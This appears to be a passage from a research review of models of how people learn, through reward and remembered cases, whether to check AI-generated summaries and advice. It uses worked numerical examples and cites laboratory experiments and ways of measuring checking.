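The sign ∝ means "proportional to". An experience consists of the situation, the effort, the reward, the time taken and the situation that followed. When one act of effort leads to one reward, the procedure is Bayesian linear regression, which starts from prior guesses and fits a straight-line formula to data. The model divides the prediction error among the features that were present, and the weights the person is least sure of change most. If a reward is still to come, the model uses its prediction instead.

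To choose, the person draws a few sets of weights at random from their current beliefs, averages them, and picks the effort that looks best under the average. Lieder and colleagues used two draws in all their simulations. Because the draws are random, an uncertain weight sometimes comes out high, so the person occasionally explores an effort that their best guess would rule out. The randomness also sometimes lets them make less effort after a bad experience, which works against the lasting caution of the hot stove effect.

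When effort can vary continuously, people look for the best level by starting from the one they used last time and adjusting gradually. Someone who has just skimmed ten summaries starts the next document by skimming it too. Under time pressure, they may not increase their effort much, even if that document is a contract that needs careful reading.

### What one caught error changes

A small example with made-up numbers shows how learning spreads. Suppose the worker distinguishes two topics, contracts and reports, and two kinds of source, scanned and digital. The worker is sure that a full check saves 0.6 minutes before topic and source are considered. The worker's best guess is that each of the four features adds 0.1 minutes, with a standard deviation of one minute. Each summary has one topic and one kind of source, so the predicted benefit of checking it is 0.8 minutes, slightly less than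 the one minute a check takes. The worker also expects the time saved to vary widely from check to check, with a standard deviation of 9.9 minutes around the prediction, because most checks save nothing and a few save a lot.

The best guess is that checking isn't quite worth the effort. But the worker decides by averaging two random draws, and that average favours checking 42% of the time.

One day the worker checks a scanned contract, catches a wrong date, and credits the check with the 100 minutes it saved. The prediction error is 99.2. With these uncertainties, the weights for "contract" and "scanned" each rise by 1% of that error, from 0.1 to about 1.1. The other weights don't change.

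| Kind of summary | Predicted benefit before | Predicted benefit after | Chance of a check before | Chance of a check after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned contract | 0.8 | 2.8 | 42% | 96% |
| Digital contract | 0.8 | 1.8 | 42% | 79% |
| Scanned report | 0.8 | 1.8 | 42% | 79% |
| Digital report | 0.8 | 0.8 | 42% | 42% |

The worker now checks nearly all summaries of scanned contracts, and most summaries of digital contracts and other scanned documents. Digital reports are neither scanned nor contracts, so the worker checks their summaries no more often than before. Tone and past trouble would affect checking in the same way. If the faulty summary sounded confident, the worker would also check other confident summaries somewhat more often, although tone is a poor guide when right and wrong summaries sound alike.

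The effect fades slowly. If every later check on a scanned contract found no error, the predicted benefit would take 90 checks to fall below a minute, compared with 22 under the simple rule with a learning rate of 0.1. This form of Bayes' rule gives old and new experiences the same weight because it assumes that the world stays the same. At the earlier example's catch rate of 1.6%, there is a 77% chance of finding another error within those 90 checks. A worker who counts each catch as saving the full loss would learn in the long run that a check saves 1.6 minutes, and would rightly keep checking.

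So the LVOC model predicts that people will check less only with certain rewards. With the experienced costs from the earlier example and no reward for a catch, the estimate settles at 0.32 minutes per check, and further experience won't correct it. Applying the model to AI advice therefore requires measuring how rewarding a catch feels to the person who makes it.

### Fits to five laboratory tasks

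Lieder and colleagues compared the model with the results of five earlier experiments, and for three of them they report numerical comparisons with two simpler models. One, an associative model based on the Rescorla-Wagner rule, links features of the stimulus directly to a control setting and strengthens or weakens those links according to the reward. The other, win-stay lose-shift, repeats whatever worked last time and otherwise switches at random.

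| Experiment | Measure of misfit | LVOC | Rescorla-Wagner | Win-stay lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual search | BIC | 1817.8 | 9763.2 | 3449.9 |
| Stroop task with rewarded colours | BIC | 45.3 | 1333.9 | 2454.8 |
| Flanker task | Mean squared error | 1.35 | 3.33 | 19.4 |

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) measures how badly a model fits and adds a penalty for each adjustable parameter. Lower is better, and researchers usually treat a difference of more than ten as very strong evidence for the model with the lower score.

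In Lin and colleagues' visual search experiment, people looked for a letter T among L's, each inside a coloured circle. During training the T was always in the green circle, and people found it faster and faster. When the T could later appear in any circle, they were slower to find it outside the green one. The LVOC model reproduced this without any parameters fitted to the data. It did less well at reproducing both people's slow improvement in training and their quick unlearning afterwards, and Lieder and colleagues suggest adding a way to discount old lessons when something changes. This matters for AI advice because developers replace the systems every few months.

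Krebs and colleagues paid people for correct answers in a Stroop task, but only when the ink was one of two colours. People learned to respond faster and more accurately to those colours. In the simulation, the error rate was 4.9% for paid colours and 11.8% for the others.

The flanker task by Braem and colleagues comes closest to the experience of accepting good advice. People named the colour of a central square with a square on either side. The task was easy if the outer squares matched the central one, but if they didn't, people needed control to ignore them. People responded faster on an easy trial after being rewarded on an easy trial than after being rewarded on a hard one. In the model, a reward reinforces whatever level of control the person was using, so people learn to use less control when they are rewarded on easy trials. A worker who is thanked for forwarding a correct summary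 may learn the same thing. However, the model predicted a difference of only 7 milliseconds, while Braem and colleagues observed 27.

The remaining two experiments, both by Bugg and colleagues, tested what people learn about features. In the first, some colour words usually appeared in a conflicting ink, and people came to exert more control when they saw those words. Adding a second clue, the font, didn't improve learning. In the model, this happens because two features that always occur together share credit for the same evidence. Similarly, an office worker whose scanned contracts all come from one supplier can't tell whether the scans or the supplier cause the errors. If that supplier switched to digital files, the worker would keep only part of their caution.

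In the second experiment, people named animals in pictures that had either the right or the wrong name printed across them. For some species, the name was usually wrong. People learned to exert more control for those species, even in pictures they had never seen. This is the best evidence in the set for the spread of learning described in the summary table above, because the new pictures shared only the species with the old ones.

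In the inhibition tasks, both rival models could only turn control on or off, while the LVOC model could adjust it by degrees, so some of its advantage over them may come from that difference. Lieder and colleagues also say that they are not committed to Bayes' rule or to random draws, and that other mechanisms could serve the same function. The data support the idea that people learn the value of effort from features, but are weaker evidence for the exact arithmetic, so the simpler update rule remains a reasonable approximation where only one kind of summary is involved.

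### Learning to try too hard

A model that adds up the effects of separate features should make errors when their combined effect is not the sum. Bustamante, Lieder and colleagues (2021) tested such a case in *Learning to Overexert Cognitive Control in a Stroop Task*. Thirty people saw colour words in conflicting ink and chose on each trial whether to name the ink colour or do the easier task of reading the word. Only one choice earned points, and people had to learn which. For the first 320 trials, certain ink colours and certain words each signalled that naming the ink colour would earn points. In the next 200 trials, some stimuli combined such a colour with such a word, and on these only reading earned points.

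Someone who adds up the two signals will be even more convinced that naming the ink is worthwhile. People did make this mistake, naming the ink more often on the combined stimuli than on comparison stimuli whose colours and words had favoured neither choice. The mistake was more frequent in groups that kept seeing trials on which a single signal was still accurate. People improved over 40 encounters with the combined stimuli, but the mistake never disappeared. Tiredness and laziness can't explain it, because either would have pushed people towards reading. The LVOC model fitted the data far better than win-stay lose-shift (BIC 4.5 against 707.8), and better than a model in which people link colours and words directly to keys (1064.2 against 3309.2 on another measure of the same behaviour).

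Office workers can make a similar mistake. Suppose that long contracts are worth checking, and so are summaries for outside clients. But when a long contract goes to an outside client, the legal department compares every line anyway, so the worker's own check is wasted. A worker who simply adds up the two features will still check these cases most carefully.

The same mechanism can lead to too little effort. Suppose an AI summarises foreign-language sources and tables reliably, but makes mistakes with tables from abroad because they swap commas and decimal points. A worker who has learned that both features are harmless will forward those summaries without checking them. Bustamante and colleagues find a hint of this effect in the Stroop experiment with paid colours. People did worse on conflicting stimuli when the word named a paid colour, perhaps because they had often seen that word on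 easy trials where they could earn the reward without much control.

One result of the 2021 experiment went against the model. Groups that saw more trials with a single signal for naming also named the ink more often on comparison stimuli that shared no features with those trials. Naming was rewarded on half of all trials in every group, so a difference in average payoff can't explain this. The experimenters suggest that people learn a general value of control faster than the value attached to particular features. A version of the model with faster general learning reproduced the spillover, but they devised it after seeing the data, and its BIC of 11.4 was slightly higher than the original's 4.5.

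For AI advice, this spillover may matter more than the neat pattern in the table. In the worked example, the worker was sure of the general value of checking, so that estimate didn't change. If the worker is instead as uncertain about it as about the other weights, the chance of checking any summary starts at 44%. After the error in the scanned contract, the chance of checking a digital report rises to 74%, although the only thing the two documents have in common is that an AI system summarised them.

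The effect of clean checks spreads in the same way. After 100 clean checks on digital reports, the worker in this version checks only 9% of digital reports. The chance that the worker checks a scanned contract also falls, from 44% to 37%, even with no new experience of contracts. Checking harmless summaries could therefore make a worker a little less likely to check risky ones.

### Rewarding effort when nothing repeats

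In most of these experiments people saw the same few stimuli repeatedly, so they might have learned only about particular words or colours. Held, Vermeylen and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning of adaptive control strategies*, ruled out that possibility in three preregistered experiments with 415 people, in which each word appeared only once. Depending on a colour cue, people judged either whether the thing the word named was larger than a basketball or whether it was alive, using the same two keys for both questions. Words were harder when the two questions called for different keys than when they called for the same key.

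One group received the larger rewards mostly for correct answers to the harder words, and the other mostly for correct answers to the easier ones. The gap in accuracy between easy and hard words was smaller in the first group. The estimated effect was 0.038 (95% credible interval 0.009 to 0.067), compared with 0.299 for the overall effect of difficulty on the same scale. Reward had no clear effect on speed. People can therefore learn from reward when to exert control even if nothing repeats, but they learned only a little in about half an hour.

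They learned more about specific items. In the second half of one experiment, every word appeared once more. The effect was 0.103 for words that had earlier earned a large reward and 0.026, too small to distinguish from zero, for words that hadn't. An office worker might likewise learn quickly to distrust summaries of one supplier's contracts, but learn much more slowly to distrust summaries that leave out conditions, whoever the supplier is.

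Held and colleagues did not fit the LVOC model. In an exploratory analysis with a different model, the group rewarded on hard words seemed to become more cautious once they noticed a conflict. Such inferences are fragile. *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* attributes reported evidence for adjustments of caution in another kind of task to flaws in the tasks and models used.

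### Newer tests and revisions

Two studies from 2025 extend the general idea to more complicated decisions. In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) had 140 students choose spaceships that flew to planets with changing rewards. The students could repeat a choice that had been rewarded, or plan by working out which ship led to the better planet. The pair of ships on offer changed on 80% of trials for one group, which made planning more useful, and on 20% for the other. In a later phase that was the same for everyone, the first group planned more, although nobody had told them that planning would be worthwhile. Their average weight on planning was 0.79, against 0.67 for the other group, on a scale from 0 to 1. However, this difference appeared only in the fitted model, not in a direct analysis of the students' choices.

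*Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (Maier, Cheung and Lieder, 2025) used decisions that resemble office work more closely. In four experiments, 2,328 people read 13 realistic moral dilemmas and saw how each of their decisions turned out. For some, weighing costs and benefits always led to a good outcome, and for others, following a moral rule did. In the first experiment, the share of cost-benefit choices rose from 52% to 68% among people for whom those choices turned out well, and fell from 56% to 44% among those for whom following the rule did.

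Some of this learning lasted. In the fourth experiment, people whose choices suggested that they had learned about ways of deciding also answered differently in a seemingly unrelated study, on average two hours later. Others seemed to learn only whether to act or do nothing. When following rules worked well, this explanation better fitted the choices of 54% to 67% of people, depending on the experiment. A worker who finds an error could similarly learn about checking, about contracts, or only about the AI system that wrote the summary. These lessons lead to different behaviour when the company buys a new system.

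Several proposed revisions concern what counts as a reward. *Individual differences in the cognitive mechanisms of planning strategy discovery* (2025) starts from the problem that outside rewards for thinking are scarce. Its models of how people learn to plan include a self-generated reward for useful information and a personal value of effort that can make thinking more or less attractive. Shi, Fei and Guo (2025), in their review *Cognitive Control Models Based on Reinforcement Learning Theory*, likewise argue that the LVOC model should allow for effort that is rewarding in itself. Both ideas weaken the prediction that the office worker's checking will decline. If knowing that a summary is right feels worth 0.7 minutes, the experienced advantage of checking in the earlier example rises from −0.68 to just above zero.

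Another revision, in *Computational Link Between Motivational Factors and Cognitive Deficits in Depression*, has the opposite effect. It adds a person's belief about how likely their effort is to affect the outcome. Someone who thinks they would miss the errors anyway has little reason to check, however often the AI is wrong. This belief could persist for a long time, because people rarely find out about errors they missed.

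### From seconds to working weeks

Learning is easier in the laboratory tasks than in office work because responses are quick and the experimenters usually show the reward straight afterwards. Participants in the study by Bustamante and colleagues made 520 such choices in one session. A worker who receives ten summaries a day would need more than ten working weeks to make as many, and may not hear about an error until a month after accepting it. The experience can then change the right weights only if the worker remembers the summary and how closely they read it. The model has a stand-in for delayed rewards, but none of the five original experiments tested it over such a long delay.

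Researchers also choose the model's features. In a Stroop task the candidates are obvious, but an AI summary has a topic, a length, a tone, a source, an author and a deadline, and the number of weights grows very quickly if the model includes combinations of these. People may also learn from features that have nothing to do with the outcome, as they did in *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior*. With enough freedom to pick features, a researcher could explain almost any pattern of checking after the fact. A fair test would be to fix the features in advance and then predict how people treat a kind of summary they haven't seen before.

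Rare events pose the greatest difficulty. In these experiments, the events people had to learn from occurred in roughly a tenth of trials or more, while in the worked example only one check in 62 catches an error. Bayesian regression handles such data by averaging over everything that has happened, but people who see a rare event only a few times a year may not average at all.

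## Predicting choices from a few remembered cases

A worker deciding whether to check a summary might think back to a few earlier ones and do what would have worked best in those cases. Such small samples usually contain no rare event, so *reliance on small samples* gives rare events too little influence on the choice, even if the worker knows how every past case turned out. In the LVOC model, by contrast, every experience changes the estimate that guides the next choice.

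Models based on small samples won four competitions to predict people's choices, according to *Humans as intuitive classifiers* (Erev and Marx, 2023). Experience can even outweigh a full description of the odds. In one experiment that Erev and Marx describe, people chose between 2 for certain and a gamble with the same average value, which paid 101 one time in a hundred and 1 otherwise. They took the gamble 55% of the time before they saw any results and 41% of the time afterwards, although they learned nothing new about the odds from the results. A notice that an AI system is wrong 2% of the time might similarly influence people most before they have used it much.

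### The naive sampler

The naive sampler is a simple model of this kind. Its one adjustable number is K, the largest sample a person might use, which Ido Erev and the economist Alvin Roth estimated at 9 from earlier experiments. For someone who chooses repeatedly between checking and not checking, it works like this:

1. On the first trial, choose at random.
2. On each later trial, pick a sample size from 1 to 9, all equally likely.
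3. Draw that many earlier trials at random. The same trial can come up more than once.
4. Work out what each option would have paid on average in the trials drawn.
5. Choose the option with the higher average.

People don't have to do any of this deliberately for the model to hold. They only have to behave as if they did. The model also assumes that they know how both options would have turned out on each past trial, which is rarely true of AI advice.

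### Checks that seldom pay, and checks that usually do

Roth, Wänke and Erev (2016), in *Click Or Skip*, tested the model on decisions about checking. In each of Studies 1 to 3, 48 volunteers, mostly students, made 100 choices between a button marked "Check" and one marked "Continue". Nobody told them the cost or benefit of checking, but after every choice the screen showed what each button would have paid. Participants earned about half a US cent per point, on top of a $7 fee.

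Study 1 imitated a car rental site whose terms sometimes hide an extra charge. Participants gave up 1 point to check, which cancelled any extra charge. In Studies 2 and 3, checking usually gave a slightly better result than continuing, but it occasionally led to a large loss, as when a driver reads a text message, or a missed bargain, as when a traveller keeps looking after finding a very cheap hotel room.

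| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue: usual payoff (90% of trials) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Continue: rare payoff (10%) | −11 | 0 | 11 |
| Check: usual payoff | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Check: rare payoff | −1 | −10 | 1 |
| Average payoff, continue | 0.7 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Average payoff, check | 0.8 | −0.1 | 1.9 |
| Checking predicted by the naive sampler | 34% | 64% | 64% |
| Checking observed | 41% | 64% | 64% |

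In Study 1, 71% of people checked on the first trial, 54% on the second and 23% on the third. Over all 100 trials they checked 41% of the time, even though checking paid more on average. In Studies 2 and 3, nearly three quarters of people checked at the start, and they went on checking about 64% of the time even though checking paid less.

In Study 1, someone who draws up to nine past trials is predicted to check if at least one of them contained the hidden charge, and to continue otherwise. Suppose the person draws four trials and one contained a charge. Continuing would have averaged (2 + 2 + 2 − 11)/4 = −1.25 points and checking (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5, so the person checks. If none of the four contained a charge, the averages are 2 and 1, and the person continues. One charge is enough to favour checking in any sample of up to nine because checking gains 10 points on that trial and loses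 1 on each of the others, or at most 8 in total.

A sample of k trials contains no charge with probability 0.9ᵏ. Averaged over the nine sample sizes:

share of samples with no charge = (0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁹)/9 ≈ 0.613

So the model predicts that someone with a long history to draw on will check just under 39% of the time. Roth and colleagues report 34%, almost five points lower, and more than half of the gap comes from the early trials. After ten trials, 35% of people still haven't encountered a charge, so in the model they have no reason to check. Averaging over all 100 trials, with a random choice on the first, lowers the prediction to 36%. The remaining two points in Study 1 may be chance variation in the simulation. The same calculation gives 64% for Studies 2 and 3, where the odds are reversed, and this matches the published prediction.

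The model does badly at the start. It predicts 50% checking on the first trial, 10% on the second and 17% on the third. People evidently began by believing that checking is wise and dropped that belief over a couple of trials. The paper mentions that they may have changed so quickly because a single check satisfied their curiosity about the button.

In Study 1, someone who always checked would have earned an average of only 10 points, or about 5 cents, more than someone who never did. That might explain why people didn't work out the better strategy, but if they didn't care, they should have chosen each button about half the time. Instead they checked less than half the time when checks seldom paid and more than half when checks usually paid. Skipping a check also saved no effort or time, because both choices took the same number of clicks.

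The sample limit K that best fitted each person in Study 1 varied widely, from 1 to at least 55, with a median of 9. Someone at the upper end would often draw samples large enough to include several charges and would usually check.

Studies 2 and 3 suggest that people could also check AI output too much if their checks usually turned up something, such as the many small inaccuracies that Xia and colleagues found in browser summaries. A worker who enjoys correcting small inaccuracies may keep comparing every summary with its source even when serious errors are too rare to justify the time, whereas someone who cares only about serious errors would learn to stop checking the same tool.

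### Cheaper checks against rewarded checks

In Study 4, 40 people could pursue a long shot, leave it alone, or check whether it would succeed. The long shot gained 10 points one time in ten and lost 1 point otherwise. Leaving it alone earned nothing. Checking gave people the better of these two outcomes, minus a number of points that varied from trial to trial.

| Condition | Average cost of a check | Bonus for checking | Average payoff of checking | Trials on which checking paid best | Checking observed |
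|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive check | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0% | 17.7% |
| Cheap check | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0% | 27.3% |
| Expensive check with bonus | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 75% | 60% |

Checking was the best strategy on average in all three conditions, since pursuing the long shot blindly paid 0.1. But without a bonus, one of the two unchecked options always turned out slightly better than checking. The person could have saved the price of the check by pursuing the long shot when it succeeded or leaving it alone when it failed.

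Cutting the cost of checking by 80% raised checking by about ten percentage points. The bonus raised it by 42 points, although both changes improved the average payoff by exactly the same amount. The bonus made checking the most profitable choice on most trials, so most small samples of remembered trials favoured it.

A strong dislike of losses, even small ones, could also explain why people responded more to the bonus than to the smaller deduction for checking. Without the bonus, a check usually lost them 0.2 points, or 0.04 with the smaller deduction. With the bonus, it usually gained them 0.2. The experiment can't separate this explanation from the effect of frequency, because the bonus changed both. The practical lesson is the same either way, and it matters for the design of AI systems because employers and developers can make checking either easier or more rewarding.

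All participants first faced the expensive check without a bonus. On their first trial 73% of them checked, but only 46% and 38% did on the first trials of the two later conditions. Their experience of unrewarding checks carried over even though the experimenters had told them that they were starting a new problem. An organisation that makes checking easier after its staff have given up on it may therefore see less improvement than one that makes it easier from the start.

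In the three-way choice, people pursued the long shot blindly on 14% to 24% of trials. They would almost never have done so if they had compared all three options on a single small sample of remembered cases, because a sample that makes blind pursuit look better than leaving the long shot alone usually makes checking look better still. Roth and colleagues fit the data better by assuming that people first use one sample to pick their favourite option without a check, then recall more cases to decide whether to check. An office worker who decides to forward a summary and only then considers checking it may be doing much the same.

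### Learning to reject good recommendations

Relying on small samples doesn't always favour accepting advice. In *The impact of experience on the tendency to accept recommended defaults*, Roth, Waldman and Erev (2024) ran two preregistered web experiments in which people made 100 choices between a recommended option and an alternative. The recommended option appeared on the left or right at random, so people could tell the options apart only by the recommendation. After each choice they saw both payoffs.

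The recommended option gave an average of 0.1 points more than the alternative in both conditions. In one condition, it gave exactly 0.1 points more on every trial. In the other, it was protective, giving 1 point less on 90% of trials and 10 points more on the remaining 10%.

In the first experiment, with 180 people, the recommended option was a button marked "recommended default for most users". On the first trial, 73% chose it. Over all trials, people followed the recommendation 88% of the time when it always paid better, but 36% when it was protective. In the second experiment, with 165 people, the computer selected the recommended option in advance, so people had to act to reject it. They accepted it 90% of the time at first. Acceptance of the protective recommendation fell to 38% by the third trial. It averaged 33%, compared with 89% for the recommendation that always paid better.

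The protective recommendation was good advice, but people followed it less than half the time, so they did worse than if they had ignored it and chosen at random. A model in which people always sample five past trials predicts an acceptance rate of 41%, because that is the chance that a sample of five includes at least one of the rare trials (1 − 0.9⁵). In the first experiment, acceptance fell to about 25% within 20 trials and then recovered to about 40%.

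The result depends on the worse option changing position, which kept people from picking it out without the recommendation. The researchers' model predicts that if the options had stayed in the same place, a recommendation would still have helped slightly, raising choices of the safe option from 40% to 46% on the last trial. They haven't tested that prediction.

An AI system gives protective advice when it tells the office worker to ask the legal department about an unusual clause. Most such questions waste an afternoon, but a few prevent an expensive dispute. The worker may learn to ignore this advice and also to forward the same system's summaries without checking them. In both cases the worker skips a precaution that usually proves unnecessary.

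In *Decisions From Valuations of Unknown Payoff Distributions*, Erev, Roth and Sonsino (2022) studied a situation closer to AI advice, in which people received valuations from two "expert systems". On each of 100 trials in the first of four experiments, people chose between keeping what they had and taking an unknown lottery. One system correctly reported the lottery's average payoff, while the other ignored the rare outcome and reported the median. With experience, people followed the accurate system less. They tended to follow whichever system had recommended the option that paid better in most cases, and whichever gave the more extreme valuation. In a later experiment, exaggerating the advantage of the better option made people choose it more often, but the effect lasted only if that option usually paid better.

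These people could not check the valuations, only decide whose to follow. Participants in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment with 160 rounds of AI recommendations, could not check the advice either. Sometimes a recommendation contradicted something they were nearly certain of. On the task after that, they moved towards the AI's recommendation by 0.7 percentage points less than otherwise expected, and two other measures of the change in their beliefs showed no clear effect. One apparent mistake thus made little difference. This fits a person who recalls a few cases from a long history, but it also fits a gradual learner with a low learning rate.

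No published experiment seems to have given people AI advice with rare errors, let them choose whether to check it, and followed their choices over many trials. The claim that small samples affect whether people check AI advice is therefore still a prediction, though experiments on very similar choices support it.

### How often checks pay, and how much

Both kinds of learning model predict that people may check too little. In the naive sampler, how much people check depends on how often checking is worth the effort. In gradual value learning, it also depends on how large the benefit is.

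This example uses the office worker's summaries and assumes for now that the worker learns the true outcome of both options, including the one not taken. The table compares the naive sampler with a learner who adjusts the two values at a rate of 0.1 and always takes the option that looks better. A check still takes a minute and catches 80% of errors.

| Errors in the summaries | True advantage of checking, in minutes | Naive sampler checks | Gradual learner checks |
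|---|---|---|---|
| 2% wrong, 100 minutes lost per error | 0.6 | 8% | about 30% |
| 2% wrong, 1,000 minutes lost per error | 15 | 8% | about 50% |
| 10% wrong, 20 minutes lost per error | 0.6 | 33% | about 60% |

Making each error waste ten times as much time doesn't change how often the sampler checks. In a sample of up to nine cases, one caught error that saves 100 minutes is already enough to favor checking, so raising the saving to 1,000 minutes makes no difference. The gradual learner does respond, because a larger loss takes longer to fade. Making errors more frequent but proportionally smaller increases checking in both models, even though the average benefit of a check stays the same. A worker who averaged over a very long history would check everything in all three scenarios.

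Amounts still affect the sampler's choices to some extent. If an error wasted only five minutes, catching one could no longer make up for eight checks that found nothing, and a larger share of samples would favour accepting the advice.

If people decide by recalling a few past cases, telling staff about one disastrous error will have little lasting effect, while regularly catching small errors will keep them checking. If people learn gradually, hearing about the disaster should help too. *Reminders of past choices bias decisions for reward in humans* explains that someone who samples past rewards, favoring recent ones, would arrive at the same values as a gradual learner if they drew an unlimited number of samples. The two models' predictions differ when people draw only a few samples.

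Erev, Cohen and Yakobi (2022), in *On the descriptive value of the reliance on small-samples assumption*, compared the two models using data from 246 people. Each person had chosen repeatedly between a safe option and two risky ones, under different levels of tax on one of the risky options. They fitted each model to a person's choices at some tax levels and then predicted the same person's choices at another. Both models allowed for the same kind of random error, so they differed only in how they assumed people learn. The sampling model predicted better for 64% of people.

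Spektor and Wulff had interpreted the same data differently. They fitted a gradual learning model and concluded that about a third of people reacted almost entirely to the last outcome, while the rest averaged over many. Such a mixture can produce the same overall choices as people relying on small samples of past outcomes. But the gradual model then predicts that people react to the latest outcome more than twice as strongly as they did. Also, in the first experiment on recommended defaults, people who reacted more to the latest outcome were no more likely to reject the protective recommendation.

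In the tax experiments, people repeated their previous choice about 80% of the time, while the two models predicted between 53% and 71%. People may therefore keep accepting advice partly for reasons unrelated to what they have learned about the value of accepting it.

The timing of people's reactions is harder to explain by gradual learning. A gradual learner should react most strongly right after a rare, extreme outcome and then slowly forget it. In experiments that Erev and Marx review, people were least likely to choose the option favoured by such an outcome when three trials had passed, and most likely to choose it after 11 to 16 trials. They propose that people look for past occasions that resemble the present one, including in what had just happened. Just after a rare event, people have few similar occasions to draw on, because few past occasions directly followed such an event.

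If the same applied to AI advice, a worker who found a serious error might do their most careful checking a dozen summaries later, rather than straight away. The evidence comes from gambles repeated every few seconds, so that number is not a reliable estimate for AI advice. Researchers could still use records of checking to see whether the reaction to an error is strongest at once or grows later, which would help tell the models apart.

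### When people don't see what they missed

After every trial, participants in the checking experiments saw what each choice would have paid. Roth and colleagues call this a limitation because people often don't find this out in ordinary life. A worker who never hears about an error can't recall it when later deciding whether to check.

If one in five errors surfaces, as assumed earlier, only 0.4% of acceptances lead to a visible loss. Suppose the worker compares a few remembered acceptances with a few remembered checks and gets no satisfaction from catching an error. The remembered acceptances then include a loss only about 2% of the time, so the worker checks about one summary in fifty. A worker who saw every outcome would check one in thirteen. The gradual learner described earlier, who depended on surfaced errors, checked about one in ten. The two models therefore differ more for real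 AI users than for people who see every outcome.

*On the Decision to Explore New Alternatives* (Teodorescu and Erev, 2013) tested what happens when people see only the result of their own choice. Twenty students repeatedly pressed keys in a grid of 144. Keys they had already tried paid nothing. In one condition, students who pressed a new key lost 1 unit of money nine times in ten and gained 10 otherwise, so trying new keys was worthwhile on average. In the other, they gained 1 nine times in ten and lost 10 otherwise, so trying new keys lost money on average.

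In the last 20 of 100 trials, people tried new keys 31% of the time when it was worthwhile and 69% when it wasn't. The naive sampler would give about 39% and 61%. The result also bears on the hot stove effect. A gradual learner with a learning rate of 0.1 would have given up new keys permanently after the first loss of 10 if they always took the option that looked better and learned only from the keys they pressed. Nearly everyone must have had such a loss by the last 20 trials, yet most kept trying new keys. So a single bad error in AI advice may not make people cautious for as long as this simple form of gradual learning predicts, although a study of 20 students with little money at stake is thin evidence.

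Office workers also have far more time between cases than people in these experiments, but this may matter less than it seems. Roth and colleagues cite a study by Danziger and colleagues in which people made only one choice a day and still gave rare events too little weight.

The model's weak point is its assumption that people draw their memories at random. Erev and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary button that pays 4 points on every fifth trial and loses 1 point on all others. Most people would presumably soon learn to press it on every fifth trial, but the model, with values fitted to the tax experiments, predicts that only 29% would press it on trial 100, when it pays. Erev and colleagues suggest that people try to recall the most similar cases, and that their recall looks random only when they can't tell which cases are similar.

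How often people check AI advice depends heavily on whether they can see a pattern in its errors. Suppose a system's summaries are wrong for 10% of scanned contracts and almost never wrong for other documents. A worker who has noticed this, thinks back only to other scanned contracts, and knows how those summaries turned out would check about a third of scanned contracts. If the worker can't tell which summaries are risky, the same errors are scattered among hundreds of correct summaries. When only 1.6% of cases contain a catch, the worker would have to think back over 43 summaries to have an even chance of recalling one.

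## Measuring whether checking declines with use

The learning models predict that people whose checks are seldom worth the effort will check less as they gain experience. Testing this prediction requires a measure of checking. The share of advice that people follow is the easiest figure to collect, but it doesn't measure checking.

A worker who compares every summary with its source still forwards most of them unchanged, because most are right. At the 2% error rate used earlier, a worker who catches four in five errors changes 16 summaries in 1,000 and forwards 984 unchanged, while a worker who never checks forwards all 1,000 unchanged. There is a 20% chance that the careful worker changes nothing in the first 100 summaries, in which case the two workers' records look the same.

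Someone who checks AI advice and someone who accepts it without checking can be told apart only when the advice is wrong. For this reason, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with AI advice about listings from the German market, scores people separately on cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. Rejections of right advice are also worth counting, because someone who distrusts all advice will reject every error without checking.

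### What each measure misses

| Measure | What to count | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Known mistakes, put into the advice on purpose, that people catch | Checks on correct advice, and checks that don't find the mistake |
| Sources opened | Items for which the person opened the original document | Checks made from memory or in another program |
| Time on evidence | Seconds with the original on screen | Whether the person was reading or on the phone |
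| Corrections | Changes that people make to the advice | Checks that find nothing to change |
| Self-reports | What people say about their own checking | Whatever they didn't notice or have forgotten |

**Sources opened.** A log of opened documents is direct evidence that someone looked, but it covers only the program that keeps it. In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Irger and colleagues (2026) observed ten scientists who study where cells sit in tissue. The scientists analysed their own data with Claude Science, Anthropic's AI agent. All ten inspected images to judge the agent's work, but four did some of this in a separate image viewer, and a fifth asked for the viewer and never got it to work. A log kept inside the agent would miss what those four did in the viewer. One of the four got a working view only 24 minutes after the first failed attempt.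 That effort was part of a check as defined here, but a count of opened images would not include it.

**Time.** Hugie and colleagues cite a study by Mozannar and colleagues in which 21 programmers reviewed their coding sessions and labelled what they had been doing. On average, they had spent 22.4% of the time thinking about and verifying suggestions from the coding assistant Copilot, some of it after accepting a suggestion. A programmer may press "accept" to insert the code and then check it before relying on it, so pressing the button is not always acceptance in the sense used here. Experimenters can also spoil a timing measure by accident. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* kept everyone on each listing for at least 20 seconds, so its times can't identify people who would have decided in three seconds.

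**Corrections** become rarer when the AI improves, however carefully people check, and they include changes of style that have nothing to do with errors.

Self-reports can be badly wrong. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 causal inference specialists analyse a dataset with an AI coding agent and recommend a policy. On each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent favoured. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, against the 50% expected by chance. Yet when they explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments but only 15% mentioned the agent.

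The coin flip is useful because it measures the influence of AI advice on questions with no right answer, where nobody could plant an error. But it measures deference rather than checking, since a specialist who examined both options carefully and found the agent's case more convincing would also count as having followed its advice.

**Planted errors** give the measure closest to what an organisation cares about, because catching an error avoids a loss. The share caught depends on both how often people check and how often a check finds the error. If workers catch 17% of planted errors, they might be checking about a fifth of the summaries and finding four in five of the errors in them, or checking every summary and finding one error in six.

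The choice of errors also affects the measurement. Hugie and colleagues describe an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI estimate. The experts gave inaccurate AI estimates more weight when these agreed with their own initial mistakes. An error that matches what the worker expects to read may be similarly hard to catch. If such errors make up a larger share of the late errors than of the early ones, checking will seem to decline even if it hasn't.

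### How many planted errors are enough

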